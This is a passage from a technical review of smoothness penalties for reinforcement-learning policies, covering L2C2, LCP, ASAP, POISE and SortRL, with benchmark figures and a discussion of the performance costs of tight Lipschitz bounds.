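4. Add the average over the batch to the actor's loss, and a similar penalty on the value function to the critic's loss.

The box expands when the state changes quickly, so the method needs no fixed noise scale. Its derivation starts from a hard limit on the local Lipschitz constant, but the final penalty is an average over sampled points. This average can be small even if the policy jumps at a few of them, so the penalty doesn't bound the local constant.

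On four simulated tasks with noisy observations, L2C2's returns matched or exceeded those of the unpenalised agent. In a pendulum swing-up task, L2C2 scored 694, compared with 650 without a penalty and 240 with CAPS. CAPS made the policy too smooth to switch from swinging the pendulum up to balancing it. Kobayashi used the settings from the published CAPS code without tuning them for these tasks, which may have put CAPS at a disadvantage. Removing the value-function penalty from L2C2 made little difference.

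Later users found that L2C2 often smoothed too little. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, trace this to three design choices. One is that each point's weight depends on the largest of a set of random numbers, one per state dimension. With 50 dimensions, the largest averages 0.98, so nearly every point gets a weight of about 0.01. The new version raises the distance to a power that brings the average weight to about 0.1.

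The second choice was the Hellinger distance between action distributions, which cannot exceed 1. If the means of two Gaussian policies are 10 standard deviations apart, the squared distance is 0.999996 and hardly changes when the means move closer, so its gradient is almost zero where the policy is steepest. Kobayashi and Yamanaka use KL divergence instead, which is 50 for the same two policies and falls quickly as the means move closer. They also give more weight to the worst points in the batch instead of averaging them all equally. The new version smoothed more without losing control performance on three benchmark tasks with two learning algorithms. On a real four-legged robot, it produced smoother, more energy-efficient walking that coped better with sudden changes in the commanded speed.

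Researchers often train humanoid robots with another penalty, called the Lipschitz-constrained policy (LCP). *DAMP* (2026) adds it to PPO as the average of ‖∇<sub>s</sub> log π(a|s)‖² over the states and actions the robot encounters. Despite its name, LCP does not enforce a Lipschitz constant. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation σ and a mean with slope μ′, the average is μ′²/σ². A slope of 20 with σ = 0.1 gives a penalty of 40,000, and doubling σ cuts it to 10,000 without changing the slope. Many robots act on the mean alone after training, so part of the reduction in the penalty may not make their actions smoother. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier studies on humanoids used LCP mainly to reduce oscillation and usually applied the same constraint in every direction.

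Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, compares each action with the one that an additional output head predicted from the previous state. It also penalises a<sub>t+1</sub> − 2a<sub>t</sub> + a<sub>t−1</sub>, a term from an earlier method, Grad-CAPS. This expression is 0 for the actions 0, 0.5, 1 and −2 for 0, 1, 0, so it penalises reversals but not steady changes. The table shows their PPO results as return followed by smoothness score, which is the sum of the frequencies in the action sequence, weighted by amplitude. Lower scores mean smoother actions.

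| Method | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,434 / 1.50 | 2,902 / 1.71 | 2,654 / 1.76 |
| CAPS | 2,185 / 1.26 | 2,362 / 0.28 | 2,179 / 0.57 |
| L2C2 | 1,393 / 1.46 | 2,345 / 1.34 | 2,014 / 1.69 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,419 / 1.12 | 2,737 / 0.19 | 1,967 / 0.34 |
| ASAP | 2,574 / 1.09 | 2,691 / 0.18 | 3,128 / 0.35 |

Here CAPS smooths well and L2C2 hardly at all, though one might conclude the opposite from Kobayashi's returns alone. The standard deviations of the returns are around 1,000 in Hopper and Walker, so many of the differences in return could be due to chance. The smoothness score describes only the actions an agent took in the states it visited, so it is not a Lipschitz constant, and a policy with a low score could still be very steep elsewhere.

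Some of these methods can be combined with special architectures such as LipsNet, which rescales the actor's output at each decision so that the actor's slope matches a learned value. This targets the local Lipschitz constant but adds computation on the robot. On the Walker task, adding ASAP to LipsNet raised the return from 3,942 to 4,475 and cut the smoothness score (lower is smoother) from 0.92 to 0.49.

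### Regularising the critic

Reducing a critic's Lipschitz constant in the state is an indirect way to get a smoother actor. Adding a function of the state alone to Q(s, a) can make the critic much steeper without changing the best action. The actor's smoothness is a matter of how far the best action moves as the state changes, which, as shown earlier, depends on the critic's slope and curvature in the action.

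*POISE* penalises this movement directly. During critic training, it measures how much the critic's action gradient changes between a stored state and the next one, then divides the squared change by the curvature, as in the earlier formula for lost value. It does the same for the state change with each coordinate's sign randomised. Actor training is unchanged. Across six control tasks with TD3, the smoothness score fell by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for the best earlier method. Return rose by 14% on Ant and fell by 11% on Hopper, and the differences on the other four tasks were within the uncertainty.

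*POISE* does not bound the Lipschitz constant of either the actor or the critic. Its theory also assumes that the best action stays on the same peak of the critic, so it does not cover jumps between peaks.

Chen, Liu and Katz (2024), in *Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation*, smooth the critic to make the policy robust to errors in the simulator. They take one step against the critic's gradient to find a nearby state with a low Q-value, use that state's value in the training target, and penalise the squared difference between the critic's outputs at the two states. In tests with 121 combinations of altered mass and friction, this improved on earlier methods in several of the simulated robot tasks. To justify the penalty, they prove that the optimal worst-case value function is Lipschitz if the reward and all the possible dynamics are Lipschitz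 and γ is small enough. They acknowledge that their robots do not strictly meet this condition, because velocities jump when a foot hits the ground.

### What a small constant costs

As in the earlier example of a critic with two peaks, a small constant forces a controller to switch gradually. With a constant of 4, its output can change from −1 to 1 only between observations at least 0.5 apart, and with a constant of 3, they must be at least 0.67 apart. Between them, the controller applies less than full force. In the pendulum experiment, where the best policy switches abruptly, tightening the bound from 4 to 3 clearly harmed performance, while policies trained with any of the looser bounds earned about the same reward as those trained with no bound. In behaviour cloning, Wu and colleagues likewise found that a very small bound often lowered the return when there was no noise.

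Smoothing can also disrupt training. L2C2 delayed or prevented learning in some runs on Ant, which Kobayashi attributes to reduced exploration. On a task where a robot arm lifts a cube, ASAP barely changed the average return (134 compared with 136) but raised its standard deviation from 15 to 32. Kwak and Hwang suspect that some runs explored too little.

Other results show little loss of performance or even a gain. L2C2 raised the return in Kobayashi's Hopper task from 1,562 to 2,092, probably because smoother actions avoided risky exploration. In a task where a robot arm has to reach a target, ASAP reduced the average position error from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. SortRL matched its teacher in the Atari games without perturbations but did slightly worse than its teacher in two classic control tasks, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander.

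The distance between observations that need different actions probably explains much of this variation. If SortRL takes different actions on two screens and certifies both at 5/255, the screens must differ by more than 10 brightness levels in at least one pixel. Otherwise, it would have to take both actions on a screen halfway between them. Video games usually meet this requirement easily, because moving a car or a ball by one pixel changes some pixels by much more. In the pendulum task, the angle and velocity vary continuously, so states that need opposite torques can be arbitrarily close together.

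### When the final action is still an argmax

Reducing the Q-network's Lipschitz constant L does not make the greedy policy Lipschitz, and it does not necessarily make the policy more robust. Dividing every Q-value by 100, for example, shrinks L and the action gap by the same factor, so the robust radius stays the same. Rescaling all rewards also leaves the radius unchanged.

Similarly, when Gogianu and colleagues divide their network's output by ρ, training changes, but at any given moment the agent picks the same action as it would without the division. A smaller Lipschitz constant L strengthens the margin certificate only if the gap between the top two action scores does not shrink with it. SortRL fixes L at 1 and trains for a wide gap, which is why so many of its actions can be certified. Its policy is still discontinuous at ties because it takes the highest-scoring action. Even in BankHeist,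 where 99.69% of its actions were certified at ε = 1/255, about 3 in every 1,000 had no guarantee.

For continuous actions, a Lipschitz-bounded actor outputs the action directly, so its bound limits how much a change in the input can alter the robot's action at each step. The environment can still amplify the small remaining difference in actions over many steps.
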